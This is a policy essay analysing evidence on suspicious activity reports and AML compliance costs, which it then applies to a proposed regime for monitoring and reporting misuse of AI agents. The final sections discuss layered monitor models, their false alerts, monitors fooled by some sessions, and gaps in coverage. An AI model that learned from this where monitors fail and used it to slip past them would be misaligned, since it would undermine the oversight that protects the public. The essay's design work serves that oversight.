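A suspicious activity report (SAR) is useful only if somebody reads it and acts, for example by opening a case, freezing money or asking a bank for records. Supporters of the financial rules point out that most investigations of financial crime involve a report. Critics reply that most reports lead to no action. Both can be right, because the reports used in investigations may be a small share of those filed. How much crime the rules prevent is a separate question and much harder to answer.

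### Most cases involve a report

In fiscal year 2025, IRS criminal investigators searched Bank Secrecy Act data in 94 per cent of their cases, though this figure doesn't show how often they found anything. The main subject appeared in at least one filing in 88.6 per cent of the investigations they opened that year, and in a SAR in 79.7 per cent. Among cases that investigators recommended for prosecution, the share with a filing on the main subject was stable, at 87.3 per cent for fiscal 2022 to 2024 (IRS 2025) and an average of 88.6 per cent for fiscal 2023 to 2025.

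The share varies by crime. From 2023 to 2025 it was 99 per cent for refund fraud but 63 per cent for employment tax evasion. Some filings may have played no part in the case, such as the routine currency transaction reports (CTRs) filed on any business that takes a lot of cash.

The IRS also reports a 98 per cent conviction rate for cases with a filing, while IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* gives 89 per cent for all its cases. It would be wrong to credit the filings with the difference, because the two rates probably count different things. If 88.6 per cent of cases had a filing and a 98 per cent conviction rate, the rest would need a rate of only about 19 per cent to bring the average down to 89, which is hard to believe. The first rate also covers three years and the second only one.

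The share of cases with a report is lower at the FBI. The table combines FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* and *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*.

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR, 2024 | The same, 2025 | SARs on the programme's subjects, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex financial crime | 32% | 38.8% | 14,167 |
| Drug trafficking by organised crime | 40% | 47.6% | 2,173 |
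| Transnational organised crime | 20.8% | 32.8% | 1,166 |
| Public corruption | 24.7% | 27.4% | 1,990 |
| International terrorism | 16.2% | 15.1% | 636 |

The SARs in the last column add up to 20,132, or about 0.4 per cent of the 4.8 million that firms filed that year. Other agencies use SARs too, and some reports become relevant years later, so the share that eventually concerns a suspect must be higher. But even in the FBI's drug programme, where nearly half of all investigations were linked to a report, those reports were a tiny share of what banks filed.

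FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. About 2.52 million were made with FinCEN's own search tool, roughly 10 per cent more than the year before, and federal agencies made the other 61.4 million through their own systems. FinCEN's review of the previous year mentioned 2.3 million searches, but that figure covers only its own tool and is not comparable with the 2025 total. FinCEN does not say how many of the searches found anything.

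Investigators value the data. In a survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 per cent of staff at six federal agencies said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often finding them useful for identifying new suspects or widening a case. GAO surveyed a representative sample of 5,257 people, which makes this better evidence than FinCEN's own surveys. In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91 per cent of respondents called the data valuable, but only about 1,400 people answered, and the search tool had over 12,000 users the year before. Response rates for FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 were only 2 to 10 per cent, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). FinCEN's results may overstate the data's value, because people who find it useless have little reason to respond.

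### How many cases start with a report

Whether a report started a case is a stricter test than whether a suspect appears in the database, because a report that starts a case reveals something the authorities did not know. The IRS and its critics seem to disagree widely about how often this happens. The IRS's summary of its 2025 figures has "89.3%" beside the words "initiated from a SAR". Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, writes that SARs initiated only 11.7 per cent of IRS investigations. Anthony works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Bank Secrecy Act.

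Both percentages come from the same data, but they have different denominators. Of all the investigations the IRS opened, 11.7 per cent began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing of any kind. Of those, 89.3 per cent began with a SAR. So about 10.4 per cent of all investigations (0.117 × 0.893) began with a SAR. Anthony mislabels the 11.7 per cent as the share for SARs alone.

The number of cases in Anthony's title is also slightly off. Anthony did not have the IRS's total for 2025 and estimated it at 2,631 from earlier years. Multiplying this by 10.4 per cent gives 275. Anthony presents this as the number for all Bank Secrecy Act reports, but it again counts only SARs. The total in the IRS's annual report is 2,792 investigations, so about 327 began with a filing: 292 with a SAR, 30 with a CTR and 5 with a form on which businesses report large cash payments.

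These corrections do little to weaken Anthony's main point. If each of these cases began with a single report, the IRS opened about one case for every 16,000 SARs that firms filed, and about one for every 700,000 CTRs. But the IRS is only one agency, and with about 2,000 special agents it could not have opened many more cases however good the reports were. FinCEN does not publish how many FBI cases began with a report. It says only that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in fiscal 2025, which could include people the FBI would have arrested without the reports.

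The 11.7 per cent share also looks better when compared with that of the IRS's own auditors, who check tax returns and can pass on suspected crimes. They were the source of only 4 per cent of the agency's criminal investigations in fiscal 2024, according to ICIJ's *IRS criminal referrals to US prosecutors hit a 40-year low in 2024* (2024). Reports from banks and other firms therefore lead to nearly three times as many cases as audits do, though the audits' share had fallen by almost half in four years.

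The reports' share has fallen too. It was 15.8 per cent in fiscal 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on use of Bank Secrecy Act reporting data* (2023). But it was 13 per cent for 2020 and 2021 combined, so part of the later decline is a fall from an unusually high point.

Anthony argues that it matters legally whether reports start cases or help with them later. The government justifies mandatory reports by saying that crimes would otherwise go unnoticed. If most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime, the investigators could get a warrant for the suspect's bank records instead. Anthony recalls William Fox, a former FinCEN director, saying he was pleased that the FBI used the data until he learned that it was valued as a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

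Investigators can use a warrant only if they know which bank to send it to, but they can find that out through section 314(a) requests. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. Anthony's argument is therefore fairly strong for CTRs, which mostly repeat facts in the bank's own records. It is weaker for SARs, because a SAR also contains the bank's explanation of why a customer looked suspicious. Without the legal requirement to report, the bank might never have investigated the customer or written anything down.

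### Ten cases and a thousand reports

Suppose banks file 1,000 reports in a year when the police work on ten cases. In each of nine cases, the police search the database and find four reports on the suspect, or 36 in total. They learn something new from twelve of these reports, and one of those twelve led them to open one of the nine cases.

| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases had a report on the suspect? | 9 of 10 | 90% |
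| How many cases began with a report? | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| How many reports concerned a suspect? | 36 of 1,000 | 3.6% |
| How many reports told the police something new? | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |

An official defending the system can cite the 90 per cent figure, and a critic can cite the 1.2 per cent. The two figures differ so much because there are a hundred times as many reports as cases.

If the banks became more afraid of fines and filed another 4,000 reports, all on innocent customers, the police would still find a report on the suspect in nine of ten cases, but the share of reports that give them new information would fall from 1.2 to 0.24 per cent. If the banks reported every customer, the police would find a report in all ten cases. The defensive filing that Takáts worried about can therefore leave the share of cases with a report unchanged or even raise it. A government that judged its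 reporting rules by this share would not detect defensive filing and could mistake more useless reports for success.

### Few agencies record which reports help

Finding the numbers in the last row of the table would require someone to record which reports were useful, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not. FinCEN can see who searched its database but not what resulted, so it cannot tell banks which of their reports were useful.

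Congress tried to fix this in the law it passed in January 2021. The law requires the Justice Department to report every year how often filings contain information investigators can act on, how long it takes for anyone to use them, and how much they contribute to arrests and convictions. The department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of these statistics. It mainly described how 12 agencies used the filings.

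Officials gave GAO several reasons why the use of reports is hard to track. An investigator may read more than 100 filings for one case, each leading to others, and only some of them help. A SAR may lead to a bank account whose records become the evidence in court, but the Justice Department's case systems do not record where such evidence came from. Nobody has defined "using" a report, which could mean anything from checking an address to opening a case. Because SARs are secret, prosecutors generally avoid citing them in court papers, so there is no convenient record of their use there. Department officials said it would cost too much to go back at the end of a case and work out how reports were used, since a case can last years and involve thousands of documents.

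The department's report also left out data that two agencies already had. The IRS tracked which cases began with a filing, and the Secret Service counted the investigations in which it used one (313 in 2020 and 275 in 2021). The department had asked both agencies for the data by email but did not follow up. The person responsible for such requests at the IRS had left, and Secret Service officials told GAO they knew of no request.

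The department has since surveyed its agencies on what they could record, and its second annual report contained more statistics, so GAO closed its recommendations. But in February 2024, GAO still found no complete federal data even on how illicit finance investigations end. The best partial source, a database kept by federal prosecutors, lists 971 defendants with guilty outcomes in money laundering cases in fiscal 2022. Firms filed 4.3 million SARs that year. Comparing the two numbers is a poor way to judge the reports' value, because many SARs concern fraud or other crimes, and the number of convictions does not show how many depended on a report.

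GAO also found no comprehensive statistics linking reports to legal outcomes in Britain, Canada or Australia. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports in Europe further, a share unchanged since 2006. Like the Danish and American follow-up rates given earlier, this figure depends on what each country counts as follow-up.

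The Egmont Group, the international association of financial intelligence units, describes the same problem in its *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) but does not update Europol's percentage. It finds that in countries with weaker systems, defensive or poor reports, particularly from firms outside finance, make it harder to produce actionable intelligence. It also mentions scarce resources and weak feedback.

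Some evidence from Britain suggests that banks send better reports when they get feedback. Britain's financial intelligence unit once moved staff from talking to banks to processing the growing number of reports, and officials told GAO that the quality of the reports then fell. The Financial Action Task Force, in its 2018 review of Britain, also thought the lack of feedback had seriously reduced the reports' value. Neither is a controlled test, but a bank that never hears back will plausibly keep sending the same kind of report.

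About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, which told GAO that it could not practicably give every institution its own feedback. But the ten largest filers submitted about 45 per cent of SARs in fiscal 2024, so FinCEN could cover that share by giving feedback to only those ten.

In March 2025 the IRS announced a similar programme, CI-FIRST, which gives banks figures on how IRS investigators use the banks' SARs and advice on what to include. IRS headquarters deals with the largest institutions, and local offices deal with smaller ones. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, welcomed the programme and called the lack of constructive feedback a major barrier to disrupting criminal networks. The IRS has not yet published evidence on whether the reports have improved.

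### When a bank reports a client and keeps moving the money

Filing a SAR does not stop a transaction. The bank may keep the account open, and the law does not require it to wait for an answer from the government. The FinCEN Files, a 2020 investigation by ICIJ and BuzzFeed News, showed how much suspicious money can move through banks as a result. The journalists obtained more than 2,100 leaked SARs, in which banks had flagged over 2 trillion dollars of transactions between 1999 and 2017.

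In one case, HSBC filed a report with the government in October 2013 on money flowing to Hong Kong accounts that belonged to WCM777, a fraudulent investment scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. The bank noticed the fraud and kept reporting it over the following months, but did not close the account until the spring of 2014. By then the victims' savings were gone.

The leak is weaker evidence of how often this happens. The 2 trillion dollars is the total value of transactions that banks found suspicious, and some of those were surely legal. The documents were also an unrepresentative sample. They made up less than 0.02 per cent of the SARs that firms filed between 2011 and 2017, and many were gathered in response to requests by congressional investigators. A bank can also have a good reason to keep a suspect's account open. The police sometimes ask it to do so because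 they want to trace the money, and closing the account would warn the suspect.

Still, the case shows a weakness in dividing the work between banks and government. A bank meets its duty to report once it files a SAR, but the government may have no one free to read it. Each can assume that the other will deal with the customer, while the bank keeps earning fees from the account.

FinCEN also acts directly on reports of online fraud, such as fake invoices, through its Rapid Response Program. When a company or person loses money, FinCEN asks financial intelligence units abroad to find and freeze the funds. In fiscal 2025 the programme handled 392 referrals concerning $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million of this, about half, and victims got back $95.5 million.

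FinCEN can state far more precisely what these 392 referrals achieved than what 4.8 million SARs did. These cases are easier because the victim knows about the crime and there is a payment to trace. But the programme also has three features that a regulator could copy: the report goes to someone who can freeze the money, it arrives while there is still money to freeze, and FinCEN measures the results in dollars afterwards.

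### One dollar in a thousand

The best-known attempt to judge the whole regime is Ronald Pol's paper *Anti-money laundering* (2020). Pol asks in the subtitle whether the regime is the world's least effective policy experiment. According to Pol, governments wanted to use the movement of money to detect and prevent serious crime and so reduce the harm it causes, but they never set measurable goals for this. Since 2014 international reviewers have rated countries on "effectiveness", but Pol argues that these ratings still do not measure whether crime has fallen.

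Pol therefore judges the rules by how much criminal money the authorities intercept. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the main result, which is that criminals generate an estimated 3 trillion dollars a year and the authorities intercept about 3 billion, or 0.1 per cent. Banks and other businesses spend more than 300 billion dollars on compliance, over a hundred times what the authorities intercept. Pol accepts that the data are poor and that the findings cannot be definitive.

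The figure of 0.1 per cent is very uncertain because nobody knows how much money criminals make, but the conclusion that the authorities intercept only a small share does not depend on an exact total. If the true total were 1 trillion dollars instead of 3 trillion, the intercepted share would be 0.3 per cent. For it to reach 10 per cent, criminals worldwide would have to earn only 30 billion dollars a year, which is far below any serious estimate.

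The amount investigators intercept is also uncertain, and it varies widely from year to year because a few enormous seizures can change a year's total. The IRS said it used Bank Secrecy Act data to seize 8.2 billion dollars of assets in fiscal 2022 to 2024, but FinCEN gives an average of only 799 million a year for 2023 to 2025. If the two figures count the same thing, at least 5.8 billion of the IRS total must date from 2022, which is nearly twice Pol's estimate of 3 billion a year for the entire world. Even adding 6 billion dollars to Pol's estimate would raise the intercepted share only to 0.3 per cent.

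Another reply is that confiscation was never the only aim. If a SAR helps to convict a fentanyl dealer who has already spent the profits, the conviction adds nothing to Pol's measure. The IRS reports average prison sentences of 42 months in cases with a filing on the main subject. Some of these people would have gone to prison without the filing, but probably not all. A fair comparison of costs and benefits would have to include the crimes that the additional imprisonment prevented, and nobody has a good estimate of those.

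Comparing the 300 billion dollars with convictions alone would be just as misleading, because some of what banks spend on checking customers also protects them from fraud. They would spend part of it even if no law required it.

### Crime that does not happen

The strongest benefit could be deterrence, which these figures don't measure. If strict banks make laundering so difficult that some people give up drug trafficking or fraud, the authorities will have nothing to seize from them. A regime that deterred every criminal would intercept no money and would look like a complete failure on Pol's measure.

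A review of the evidence by the political scientist Mirko Nazzari and the criminologist Peter Reuter, summarised in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), found no evidence that anti-money-laundering laws had deterred laundering. One reason they give is that the United States and other rich countries pushed poorer ones to adopt expensive controls but did not implement critical parts of the system themselves. If so, the evidence comes from a system with large gaps, and a complete one might do better. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, are slightly more cautious. They call the regime expensive and write that it "seems far from effective", but warn that its effects are hard to measure.

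The best way to detect deterrence is to compare places or firms that a new rule affected strongly with ones it hardly affected. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams did this in Colombia, where the government made banks' controls much stricter in 2008. They compared bank deposits in towns with a lot of drug trafficking and towns with little, before and after the change. Deposits in the two groups had moved together before 2008, but then fell in the trafficking towns relative to the others, which suggests that the controls affected traffickers.

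This suggests that the rules can keep criminal money out of banks. Trafficking itself may not have fallen, because traffickers could have kept their cash at home or laundered it through shops and property. Some of the deposits may also have belonged to honest customers whom the banks no longer wanted. The change also hurt people with no connection to drugs. Banks that had relied on deposits from the trafficking towns lent less elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from them invested less, sold less and employed fewer people.

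Gara and colleagues' Italian studies of bank inspections have a similar design but measure the number and quality of reports, which is a step further from crime. Neither line of research shows whether serious crime has fallen, which was Pol's original question. One indirect test would be to track launderers' fees, which should rise if the rules make laundering harder. But fees also depend on how many launderers compete for business, so a fall in fees would not prove that the rules had no effect.

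### Who would read reports about agents

AI agents have no equivalent of a financial intelligence unit to receive reports, and no police force specialises in what agents do. The evidence on banks above suggests deciding who will act on a report before requiring anyone to write it, though this is an inference from finance.

A government office with 20 analysts who can each deal properly with 15 reports a day could handle 75,000 reports in 250 working days. The monitor in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless agent sessions, would produce that many false alerts in less than two hours. Language models could sort the reports, combine those about the same principal and put the most urgent first, so the office could take in many more than its staff can read. But a person with legal powers still has to question the suspect or ask a court for the logs. The IRS opened fewer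 than 2,800 criminal investigations in 2025, and faster reading alone would not have raised that number much.

One office also could not act on every kind of report. If an agent tries to buy a dangerous pathogen, health and security officials need to know within hours. If the pricing agents of five companies seem to be colluding, the competition authority can take months. Reports of scams should go to the police and the bank that holds the victim's money. The reporting form should therefore ask what kind of harm the deployer suspects, and the office should agree in advance with each authority on which reports it will take. If no authority is willing to act on a kind of report, deployers should not have to file it.

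The rule should also say what happens to the agent in the meantime. A deployer that reports an agent for running a scam but doesn't stop it would repeat what HSBC did with WCM777. The deployer should usually pause the agent before reporting it. If the police want the agent to keep running so they can identify the people behind it, they should ask in writing and set an end date. The deployer should then block further payments from victims where it can do so without revealing the investigation.

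### Measuring results from the first report

The Justice Department's difficulties came partly from trying to work out at the end of a case which reports had helped. A new system could record this as the case goes along. Each report would get a number, and an official who closes it would choose one of a few outcomes:

- Nobody has read the report.
- It contained nothing useful.
- It confirmed something the authorities already knew.
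- It added new information to an open case.
- It started a case.
- It led someone to stop a harm that was under way.

This takes a few seconds per report and would fill in every row of the table about the ten cases. The office should publish the results as shares of all reports, alongside the share of cases with a report, because publishing only the latter would reward overreporting. It should also record how long each report waited, since a report about an agent may lose most of its value within a day.

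A low share of useful reports could mean that the reports are bad or that nobody has time to read them. To find out which, the office could fully investigate a random sample of unread reports. If it examined 1,000 of 100,000 unread reports and found five that would have justified a case, it could estimate that about 500 of the 100,000 would have. The estimate would be rough, but FinCEN has published nothing comparable for SARs.

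None of these counts would show whether the rule prevents harm. To measure that, the government needs data from outside the deployers' own reports, such as complaints from victims or losses recorded by banks and insurers, because the number of reports will rise as soon as reporting becomes compulsory. The government could then apply the rule to a randomly chosen half of deployers a year before the rest and compare the harm done through each group's agents.

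Even this comparison could mislead. If scammers moved from the covered deployers to the others, harm would fall in one group and rise in the other, and the rule would seem to work although just as many people lost money. The government would also have to track total harm, because if that stayed the same, the rule would have only moved the harm, much as Colombian traffickers may have moved their cash out of the banks. Banking regulators can no longer run such an experiment easily, because every American bank has had to file SARs for decades. A government that requires reports about agents would have one chance to run it, before the rule applies to everyone.

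## What compliance costs and who bears it

Private firms pay most of the cost of anti-money-laundering reports, whether or not anyone reads them. In its April 2026 proposal on compliance programmes, FinCEN estimates that American banks and credit unions spend between $3.7 billion and $5.4 billion a year on their anti-money-laundering programmes. That is at least 19 times the fiscal 2025 budget of FinCEN, which collects the reports and had about $190 million that year.

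A rule on AI agents would impose similar costs. How much each firm pays would depend on which costs grow with its activity and which are fixed regardless of its size.

### What eleven banks spent

GAO's 2020 study has the most detailed breakdown. GAO chose 11 banks and credit unions of different types and sizes and worked out what each spent complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. It counted staff time, software and outside contractors, but not office space, fines or separate sanctions checks. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $100 billion in assets.

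| Part of the work | Average share of cost | Range among the 11 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers | 29% | $5 to $44 per new account |
| Finding and reporting suspicious activity | 25% | About $300 to $18,000 per SAR |
| Reporting large cash transactions | 3% | $3 to $12 per CTR |
| Audits, training and written policies | 18% | Audits alone took 2% to 18% of a bank's costs |
| Software and general contractors | 17% | Up to $3.4 million a year for software |
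| Other duties, such as keeping records of transfers | 9% | Less than 1% to 33% of a bank's costs |

The shares total 101 per cent because of rounding. They give each bank equal weight, although the largest bank spent 58 per cent of its compliance budget on customer checks. They also understate the cost of monitoring and identification, because GAO listed software separately and banks use it mainly for those two tasks.

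The SARs of all 11 banks, pooled together, cost an average of about $800 each. On average, 83 per cent of the cost of meeting the SAR requirement went on monitoring and investigating alerts, and 7 per cent on completing and filing the form. If the same split applied to the pooled average, the paperwork would cost about $56. Software that only drafts reports would therefore save little. A bank that has finished investigating a customer also saves little by not filing, which fits Takáts's account of defensive reporting.

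The cost per report also depends heavily on the case. One small bank spent about 80 hours on each of two suspected frauds against older customers. Another filed mostly on structuring and spent less than two hours on each report. A third reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports at an average cost of $4,088 each, or a little over $5 per alert.

### Why small banks pay relatively more

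The three smallest institutions spent about 2 per cent of their operating expenses on compliance, against 0.6 per cent for the three largest. Automation explains part of the gap. One small credit union searched its records by hand for every name on the government's section 314(a) lists, which took about eight hours per list. There were 28 lists in 2018, so the searches took 224 hours and made up about a third of its compliance costs. Most of the others used software and needed an hour or less per list.

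Funds transfers show the same pattern. Two community banks checked about 5,000 and 6,300 transfers by hand. This work accounted for 16 and 13 per cent of their compliance costs, respectively. The largest banks handled far more transfers, two of them over a million each, but spent almost no staff time checking them.

Some costs rise in proportion to the number of customers. When the rule on beneficial owners took effect in 2018, one credit union spent under $100 to introduce it and opened one company account that year. The largest bank spent $3.7 million, or about $100 for each of the more than 36,000 company accounts it opened.

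GAO's sample was small and not random, so these figures don't represent American banks in general. It also left out banks that had recently faced formal enforcement over their anti-money-laundering controls, which probably spend more.

Ten of the 11 banks charged customers no separate fee for compliance. The exception, a credit union, charged money services businesses a monthly fee. Some banks said they set interest rates and account fees to cover their overheads, so ordinary customers pay a little without noticing. People whom a bank turns away to save on compliance bear a different burden, which banks' accounts don't record.

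### Why the totals disagree

FinCEN acknowledges that reliable data on total costs are scarce. Its estimate for banks builds on GAO's data on 11 institutions and a survey of community banks that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in 2018. For all types of financial firm, FinCEN says only that the cost may be several billion dollars a year. Mayer Brown cites a 2024 survey that put the cost above $60 billion.

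Treating a survey's sample as typical can produce a total that is far too high, because most American banks are small. The two largest banks in GAO's sample spent $36 million between them. Even if the other nine had spent nothing, the average for the 11 would be about $3.3 million. Across roughly 9,000 American banks and credit unions, that average would give a total of almost $30 billion, at least five times FinCEN's estimate. FinCEN avoids this error by adjusting for size.

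Surveys also count different costs. GAO found the results of seven earlier studies too different to compare, because some included technology and others only staff. Refinitiv, which sells technology to financial firms, found that large institutions spent an average of $93 million a year on customer checks alone, compared with $12 million at the largest bank in GAO's sample. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another vendor, included sanctions screening in its figures. Vendors benefit from high figures, which make their software licences look cheap, but an interested source can still be right. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for lighter rules, reported median compliance costs of $24.8 million for banks with $50 billion to $200 billion in assets, not far above the $15 million and $21 million GAO reported for the two largest banks in its sample.

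Estimating worldwide compliance costs requires further guesses about wages, rules and the number of firms in each country. LexisNexis put the global cost of financial crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023, while Pol used a figure of more than $300 billion. These totals support the claim that compliance is expensive, but they are too rough to compare with the benefits.

In September 2025, FinCEN announced a plan to survey firms other than banks on how far their compliance costs overlap with work such as fraud monitoring. The survey was still a proposal at the end of April 2026, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026). FinCEN wants to try it first on money services businesses, through their trade associations. Participation would be voluntary, so firms with high costs may be the most eager to answer. The FDIC announced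 a similar survey of banks, according to Orrick's *FDIC surveys its banks for anti-money laundering compliance costs* (2025).

### Two firms that spent too little

TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the Justice Department, its managers kept budgets from rising while the bank and its risks grew, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". Its monitoring software left out whole categories of transactions, including most cheques. As a result, 92 per cent of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, and three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

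TD agreed to pay about $3 billion in all. FinCEN's part was $1.3 billion, according to Willkie's *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (2026). That $1.3 billion would have paid for about 60 years of compliance at the bank with the highest compliance costs in GAO's sample, though TD is larger than that bank.

UBS Financial Services had a similar gap on a smaller scale. In its 2018 settlement, FinCEN found that the firm's software did not properly monitor wire transfers in foreign currencies. UBS promised to fix this soon but did not, and it failed to monitor more than 50,000 further transfers worth over $10 billion, according to FinCEN's announcement of the $125 million penalty in August 2026. UBS also did not tell FinCEN that the problem was continuing. It gave too little attention to where some wealthy customers with ties to Russia and Latin America got their money, and it reported hundreds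 of suspicious transactions late.

The penalty comes to about $2,500 for each unmonitored transfer, although it also punished the other failings. FinCEN stressed that UBS was a repeat offender, so the broken promise probably cost the firm more than the original fault. InvestmentNews' *UBS hit with $125 million in AML penalties* (2026) reports that $48 million of the total is for three other regulators. FinCEN will waive up to $15 million if UBS completes an independent review of its programme and carries out the recommendations, so that part of the penalty would become compliance spending. UBS must also work with an outside firm to search for suspicious transactions it missed.

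Penalties on this scale are rare. FinCEN imposed just over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, and nearly all of it came from the TD Bank case, since that fiscal year began on 1 October 2024. Most firms pay no penalties in most years. They spend money on compliance partly to guard against a very small chance of a very large loss, and partly to satisfy examiners. In fiscal years 2015 to 2018, bank regulators cited about 23 per cent of their banks each year for violations, according to GAO, but few of those violations involved weaknesses in a bank's compliance programme as a whole.

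### The April 2026 proposal

Many of these citations lead banks to spend money on perfecting paperwork instead of finding criminals. When the Treasury announced its proposal, Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked firms to measure success "by the volume of paperwork", according to FinCEN.

The proposal divides a firm's duty into designing a programme and running it. A properly designed programme would keep the existing four pillars, but the firm would have to base its policies on an assessment of its own risks and have a compliance officer in the United States. The firm would then have to carry out the programme "in all material respects". A bank with a properly designed programme would face enforcement or serious supervisory action only for a "significant or systemic" failure to run it.

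Suppose a bank decides that restaurants with steady revenue need only light checks, and moves staff to checking newly formed companies with hidden owners. If one restaurant turns out to be laundering money, that is probably an isolated failure, and the bank should not be punished. If the bank's software ignores every deposit from one branch for two years, the failure is systemic. If the bank's own tests show that restaurants have become risky and it leaves its policy unchanged, the policy is no longer reasonably designed, and the higher bar for punishment does not apply.

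Sidley suggests that enforcement would focus on how firms run their programmes rather than on faults in design. The proposal itself is stricter, since it places no new limit on punishing bad design. The change would not have helped TD Bank, because leaving out most transactions is a failure whether it is treated as a fault in design or in operation. It would not have helped UBS Financial Services either, because the higher bar for enforcement covers only banks, and UBS Financial Services is a securities broker.

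The case for the proposal is that a bank knows its customers better than an examiner does. If it can spend less on low-risk customers without fear of criticism, it can look harder at the others and send investigators fewer useless reports. Bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a serious supervisory action, which should make treatment more consistent. FinCEN expects firms mainly to reallocate existing spending, and finds that the net change in total cost may be indistinguishable from zero. It argues that the same money would produce better results. Americans lost about $63 billion to fraud and scams in a year, after recoveries, so by FinCEN's reckoning cutting those losses by only 0.2 per cent would be worth more than $100 million. But it has no data showing that the new programmes would do this.

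The plan's main weakness is that the bank judges its own risks and has a reason to classify profitable customers as safe. FinCEN says that "paper programs" will not be enough, and examiners could still challenge an unreasonable assessment. But they would have to show more than a handful of missed cases, and the meaning of "significant" is very open to dispute. A bank could also fail in many small ways that nobody recognises as a pattern until a scandal.

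On 9 June 2026, the day public comments closed, two Republican members of the House of Representatives urged FinCEN to let firms use AI throughout their programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, published a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster still described the plans as proposals in late October. Firms would have 12 months to comply after a final rule. Pressure for stricter controls has grown abroad. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force and two other international bodies concluded in December 2026 that the United States was falling short against money laundering.

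### A million alerts at 20 dollars each

No comparable cost study exists for monitoring AI agents, so the estimates below rest on assumptions. They start from the earlier example, in which a monitor checks 100 million agent sessions a day and raises about a million alerts, almost all of them false.

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per alert and costs $60 an hour, including supervision and office space, each alert costs $20. Reviewing a million alerts a day would then cost $20 million daily, and the deployer would need about 42,000 reviewers at work every day. It would spend $7.3 billion a year, more than FinCEN's highest estimate for the programmes of all American banks and credit unions. Even at $5 per alert, the cost at the community bank in GAO's sample, it would spend $1.8 billion a year.

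Suppose an AI model can review an alert for 2 cents, as accurately as the first monitor, and people review only the alerts that remain.

| Who reviews the alerts | Alerts that reach people | Cost of automated reviews per day | Cost of human reviews per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000,000 | None | $20,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| One model, then people | 10,980 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $240,000 |
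| Two models with unrelated errors, then people | 1,070 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $41,000 |
| Two models that are both fooled by 1% of the false alerts, then people | 11,070 | $20,000 | $221,000 | $241,000 |

Automated review cuts the cost by about 99 per cent in every case. The price of the model matters much less than the number of alerts that reach a person. If each automated review cost 20 cents instead of 2, the third option would still cost about $225,000 a day.

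The first monitor also costs money because it reads all 100 million sessions. At an assumed tenth of a cent per session, it costs $100,000 a day, more than twice the cost of the reviews in the third option. Once models handle most alerts, a deployer can save more by cutting the cost of this monitor than by hiring fewer people.

Two extra models would wrongly clear about 20 of the 990 harmful sessions that the first monitor caught. Compared with error-free human review, the deployer would save almost $20 million a day, or about $1 million for each additional harmful session it missed. That saving justifies the misses if the sessions are attempts to steal a few hundred dollars, but not if they involve a dangerous pathogen. People should therefore review sessions with high-risk tools even after a model has cleared them.

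Automated checks are cheap partly because one setting applies to millions of transactions, but TD Bank and UBS also illustrate how a wrong setting can leave out an entire category without anyone noticing. A deployer might forget to connect its monitor to a new payment tool and see fewer alerts as a result. It should spend some of what it saves through automation on staging harmful sessions with every tool, to check that the monitor flags them. The American proposal's test would suit such cases reasonably well, because a regulator would not punish a deployer for missing one clever fraud but could punish it for leaving the payment tool unmonitored for months.

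### Whether fixed costs favour large deployers

Fixed costs matter more when monitoring is cheap. Suppose a rule requires every deployer to have a compliance officer, an annual audit, and software that the deployer tests regularly, and that these cost $600,000 a year regardless of the deployer's size. Monitoring adds 0.14 cents per session, the cost of the cheapest option above, including the first monitor.

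| Sessions per day | Fixed cost per session | Monitoring cost per session | Total per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Almost nothing | 0.14 cents | 0.14 cents |
| 100,000 | 1.6 cents | 0.14 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 1,000 | $1.64 | 0.14 cents | $1.65 |

The smallest deployer would pay over a thousand times as much per session as the largest, and could hardly compete. Among the banks in GAO's study, compliance costs relative to operating expenses differed only about threefold, because the law lets a small bank run a small programme. The credit union with seven staff trained them by video for $19 each and did its searches by hand. If the smallest deployer could meet its duties for $14,000 a year, like the institution with the lowest costs in the study, its cost per session would fall from $1.65 to about 4 cents.

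Basing deployers' duties on what their agents can do would be safer than exempting small deployers altogether. An exemption would give criminals a reason to use small deployers, and a large company could qualify for it by dividing its agents among several small firms. A small firm whose agents book restaurant tables might only need to keep logs and name a contact person, while an equally small firm whose agents order laboratory supplies would need proper monitoring.

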